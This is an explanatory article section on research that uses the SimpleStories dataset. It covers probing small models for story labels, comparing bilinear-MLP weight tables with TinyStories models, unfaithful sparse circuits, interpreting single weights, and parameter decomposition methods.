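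In *Sessa*, Horbatko (2026) used the dataset to compare architectures with equal numbers of parameters and the same tokenizer. The transformer reached a test perplexity of 7.67, and Mamba2, which keeps a running summary of the text, reached 7.72. With only two training runs for each, that difference is too small to mean much. Sessa, Horbatko's own design, scored 8.37. It feeds the results of attention back into later steps to preserve information over long texts, and it outperformed the other two on two artificial long-text tasks. Horbatko suspected that this feedback is of little use for short stories, and removing it improved perplexity to 8.09. That closes only about 40% of the gap to the transformer, so something else about the design must also be hurting its performance. These figures can't be compared with the V2 perplexities because the models and training differ, and the tokenizers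 may too.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reuses the topic labels and the first release's tokenizer. Its models have eight layers and a width of 512, with a separate module of about 1.6 million parameters for each of four topics: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. Stories on the other 44 topics form the core training set. These topics include "space exploration" and "outer space", so a model without the alien module could still have been trained on many stories about aliens, although the paper calls this a clean partition of the data.

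## What studies of the models' internals have found

Finke and colleagues showed that their models' internal activity contains a lot of information about a story's labels. They have much less evidence that the models are easier to interpret than TinyStories models. Other researchers did the most detailed studies, and they trained new models on the stories instead of using the released ones.

### Reading the labels from a model's activity

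Finke and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a story's labels from a model's internal activity. If a probe can pick out the stories about pirates, the activity must contain information about that topic.

A label applies to a whole story, but the model has separate activity for every token. At each layer of the 35M model, a story of 300 tokens produces 300 lists of 512 numbers. Finke and colleagues therefore pooled the lists into one per story before classifying it. Plain averaging worked poorly, probably because most tokens say little about the label. Softmax pooling, which exaggerates differences between tokens, often relied on a single token. The best method by far was a weighted sum:

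pooled activity = (1/T) × Σ (aₜ · p) aₜ

Here aₜ is the activity at token t, T is the number of tokens, and p is a learned list of numbers that determines how much each token counts. A linear classifier then turns the pooled list into a score for each option, but the probe as a whole is not quite linear because aₜ appears twice in the formula.

Finke and colleagues trained the probes on about 262,000 (2¹⁸) stories. On separate stories, probes on every model except the 1.25M one recovered the labels clearly more often than the judge model did. The best results came from layer 6 of the ten-layer 30M model, while probes on the smallest model often reached only half the best accuracy. In the 30M and 35M models, accuracy was about 30% lower near the first layers. Finke and colleagues infer that the models compute the labels internally rather than simply taking them directly from individual tokens.

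The comparison favors the probes, which had about 4,000 labeled stories per theme, while the judge had to pick from a list without seeing any examples. A probe can learn what GPT-4o-mini tends to write when a prompt asks for "playful" rather than "lighthearted", even if no reader would see a difference in style. The result is therefore better evidence about the labels than about the models. It supports the view that the judge's scores underestimate how much of each prompt setting ends up in the text.

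Finke and colleagues do not say whether they kept batches together when they set stories aside for evaluation. If they didn't, the similarity between stories from the same batch could also have helped the probes. But a theme probe on a model of width 512 has only about 33,000 parameters, so it can't have memorised very many batches.

### How much the words alone give away

Finke and colleagues repeated the test on two altered versions of the 35M model. The probes kept 50% to 80% of their relative accuracy when attention was disabled, and still reached about 40% when every parameter was reset to a random value.

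Without attention, the activity at each token depends on that token alone, and the probe has little more to go on than an unordered collection of words. That is often enough. A story containing "ship", "captain" and "treasure" is probably about pirates, whatever order the words come in. (The paper's appendix speaks of "partially" re-initialised models, so the team may have reset the attention parameters at random instead of removing attention. Some scrambled context would then remain.)

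A random embedding still gives each token its own list of numbers, so the pooled activity is a rough count of each word in the story. This helps explain how a random model reaches 40%.

Training clearly makes the activity more useful for recovering the labels. Part of the gain probably comes from learned embeddings, which tend to place related words close together. The part that depends on context is at most the 20% to 50% that the probes lost without attention. A classifier trained on each story's word counts would show how well the labels can be recovered without a language model. It might do better than the model without attention, because it would use about 4,000 counts instead of 512 pooled numbers.

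Finke and colleagues also added noise to the activity while training the probes, and moderate amounts reduced accuracy by only a few per cent. The information is therefore fairly robust, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe could recover the theme Deception from words such as "trick" and "lie" even if the theme doesn't affect what the model writes. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the story changes, much as Bigelow and colleagues did with Llama's emotion ratings.

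### Comparing the weights of two one-layer models

To compare SimpleStories with TinyStories, Finke and colleagues trained two more models, one on each dataset. Each has a single layer, a width of 512 and about 8 million parameters, and was trained for one pass over its dataset.

These models have an unusual MLP, the step that follows attention in each layer. An ordinary MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons, which makes it hard to tell from the weights alone what it will do. A bilinear MLP multiplies the results of two matrices instead:

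MLP(x) = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

W, V and P are learned matrices, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. To find how much the MLP raises the score of a possible next token o, one multiplies its output by the list of numbers uₒ that the model uses to score that token. Writing wᵢ and vᵢ for the rows of W and V, and pᵢ for the columns of P, this gives

score(o) = Σ (uₒ · pᵢ)(wᵢ · x)(vᵢ · x)

Every term contains x exactly twice. If x is a sum of contributions from two tokens, the formula splits into terms for each token with itself and terms for the pair. The pair terms describe three-token patterns, such as "three" and "little" leading to "pigs". Without attention, x contains only the current token a, with embedding eₐ, and the formula becomes

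table(a, o) = Σ (uₒ · pᵢ)(wᵢ · eₐ)(vᵢ · eₐ)

Each entry in the bigram table measures how strongly the MLP favours a particular next token, given only the current token. For example, a large entry for "once" and "upon" means that the MLP strongly favours "upon" after "once". Researchers can compute the whole table from the weights, without running the model on any text. The table leaves out everything the model does by combining tokens.

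Finke and colleagues report about 10 million entries per table. Most of the values roughly follow a bell curve, with a long tail of unusually large ones. They sorted the 10,000 largest entries into pieces of a single word, pairs of whole words, and others.

Word pieces are very common in both models. Among the top 100 entries for the TinyStories model, about 80% are word pieces, while whole-word pairs such as "ran to" and stray characters such as "œ" make up about 10% each. Across all 10,000 entries, stray characters account for 6% to 10%. The TinyStories model's largest entry links the start of the text to "once", and the link from "once" to "upon" ranks 70th. The largest entry for the SimpleStories model joins "anx" and "iety". Of the ten examples Finke and colleagues print from its top 100, only "want to" is a pair of whole words. The model's other word pairs are spread more evenly through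 the 10,000 entries.

The paper does not name the tokenizer, but it can't have been GPT-2's, whose embeddings alone would need far more than 8 million parameters at this width. The examples from both models also contain "##", which WordPiece puts before a piece that continues a word. Since TinyStories had no custom tokenizer, both models probably used the one made for SimpleStories. In that case, the tokenizer doesn't explain the difference between them. If anything, a tokenizer fitted to other stories should have split more of the words in TinyStories and left fewer whole-word pairs.

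### Whether this is better interpretability

In the conference abstract, Finke and colleagues claim that ablations on their model suite show improved interpretability compared with TinyStories. The bigram comparison is the only direct test of this claim, and the two one-layer models it uses are not part of the released suite. The probe experiments don't include a TinyStories model.

The comparison shows that repetitive text affects a model's weights. The absence of stray characters is also an improvement, because researchers don't have to spend time explaining how a model handles encoding errors. But a link from "once" to "upon" is about as easy to understand as anything in a language model, and a model with many such links might be easier to explain in full than one that had to learn subtler patterns. SimpleStories may produce a model that is more worth explaining, though not necessarily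 easier to explain.

Many of the strongest entries in the SimpleStories model's weights rejoin words that the tokenizer has split, so researchers who study these weights will first learn a lot about spelling.

A direct test would have people or an automated method spend the same effort explaining matched models trained on the two datasets, then measure how much of each model's behaviour the explanations predict. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good substitute yet for researchers' own judgment of how easy a model is to work with.

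### Circuits that look right and aren't

The most thorough circuit study, Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), uses the stories but not the released models. It builds on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each model to isolate the part responsible for a task. Drori trained such models on SimpleStories, along with ordinary dense ones, and checked whether the circuits describe what the models actually do.

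Drori used three tasks:

- completing a sentence like "when Rita was tired," with "she" or "he"
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence
- deciding whether a short sentence from the stories ends in a question mark or a full stop.

The names are the ten most common in the stories, including Mia, Leo and Samuel. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same level of performance. On the question task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

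The circuits also looked sensible. In the question circuit, one component responds positively to words like "do" and "can" and negatively to pronouns, while attention gives more weight to words near the start. So "do you" produces a positive total and "you do" a negative one, which separates many questions from statements.

Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A model trained on stories would not be expected to contain a circuit for this. Pruning still found one with about 30 nodes (individual units of the model) that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10, so the method distinguishes the two tasks to some extent, but 30 is still very few.

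Another test used sentences with two people. During pruning, one was always male and the other female, so a circuit could either match the first person's gender or take the shortcut of choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 runs that performed well on the mixed-gender sentences. Many of these circuits gave the correct answer almost no probability when the genders matched, so they had found only the shortcut.

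Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one. Part of the problem comes from normalization, a step that rescales the activity before the final prediction. Pruning makes the activity smaller, so normalization amplifies what is left, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Keeping the scale fixed led to much larger circuits, which generalised better for a larger model but worse for a smaller one.

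Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. In studies of the released models, a small, readable circuit with a good score is weak evidence until someone has tested it on sentences that were not used to select it.

### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a sparse and a dense model from Drori's project to study whether single weights have a describable purpose. Both models have the same architecture and were trained on SimpleStories. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero.

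Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set the weights in their sample to zero one at a time and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a candidate rule for when the weight matters. One weight in the sparse model, for example, matters around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

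They scored a rule by removing the weight everywhere and then restoring it only where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0002, recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else instead should recover very little. If that leaves an increase of 0.0009, recovery there is 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all positions.

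| Nonzero weights with a passing rule | Sparse model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| On the text used to write the rule | 21.4% | 13.2% |
| On one new sample of text | 17.2% | 9.0% |
| Reliably, over ten new samples | 9.6% | 1.5% |

On the strict test, over ten new samples, the sparse model's rate is more than six times the dense model's, compared with 1.6 times on the original text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested a sparse model trained on Python code and a dense one trained on general text, with reliable rates of 15.0% and 0.4%. Those two differ in training data as well as sparsity, so the SimpleStories pair better isolates the effect of sparsity.

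Even in the sparse model, only about one in ten nonzero weights has a reliable rule, and that rule describes when the weight matters but not what it contributes.

### Parameter decomposition

In a comment on Drori's post, a developer of parameter decomposition reported seeing similar problems. If a method can switch off any set of parts, it can end up with a set whose effects cancel out. The developer suggested switching off parts at random or deliberately choosing the most damaging combinations.

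Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built the random version into a method known as SPD. Dan Braun is also a co-author of SimpleStories. SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each part is a rank-one matrix, meaning it responds to one pattern in its input (V_c) and adds one pattern to its output (U_c). There can be more parts than the full matrix has rows or columns, because a model may fit more computations than that into one matrix.

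For every part and every input, a small trained network estimates a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the part by a random number:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

A part with g = 1 keeps its full strength, one with g = 0.6 keeps at least 60% of it, and one with g = 0 can be left at any strength from zero to full. Training adjusts the parts and the importance estimates so that the model's output stays the same despite this random weakening. It also penalises high values of g, so the estimates stay low unless an input needs the part. Because the parts estimated to be unneeded vary independently, the method can't rely on two of them cancelling out.

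In that paper, SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including two that its predecessor struggled with. None of these were language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, now gives example settings for SimpleStories models in the documentation for its *SPD* repository, and refers there to its own copy of the SimpleStories training code. Names such as "ss_gpt2" and "ss_llama_simple" suggest that at least some of the target models are custom, since all five released models follow the Llama design.

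No SPD results on these targets seem to have been published. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (5 May 2026) that SPD had not yet been applied to a full language model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) had applied it to a toy transformer and a single layer of GPT-2 small.

The 2026 paper introduces a successor, VPD, which looks for the most damaging ways to weaken the supposedly unneeded parts instead of weakening them at random. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to split up a whole language model and to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. That model has 67 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, so these findings are not about SimpleStories. The SimpleStories models seem to have served as test cases during the method's development.

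### SAEs and the continued use of TinyStories

No study seems to have applied SAEs or transcoders to SimpleStories models. Researchers who want to do so might first try a transcoder, which is trained to imitate what an MLP does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a model whose true features were known. The transcoder's features had an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for the SAE's.

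TinyStories had been available long before SimpleStories. When Finke announced SimpleStories, a search for "TinyStories" on the same forum returned 23 results, and researchers kept publishing work based on the older dataset. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which appeared the same month, used TinyStories because models train quickly on such simple text. According to the paper, only fairly simple circuits are expected to form in such models. Simple circuits are enough for many tests of a new method, though, and results on TinyStories are easier to compare with earlier work.
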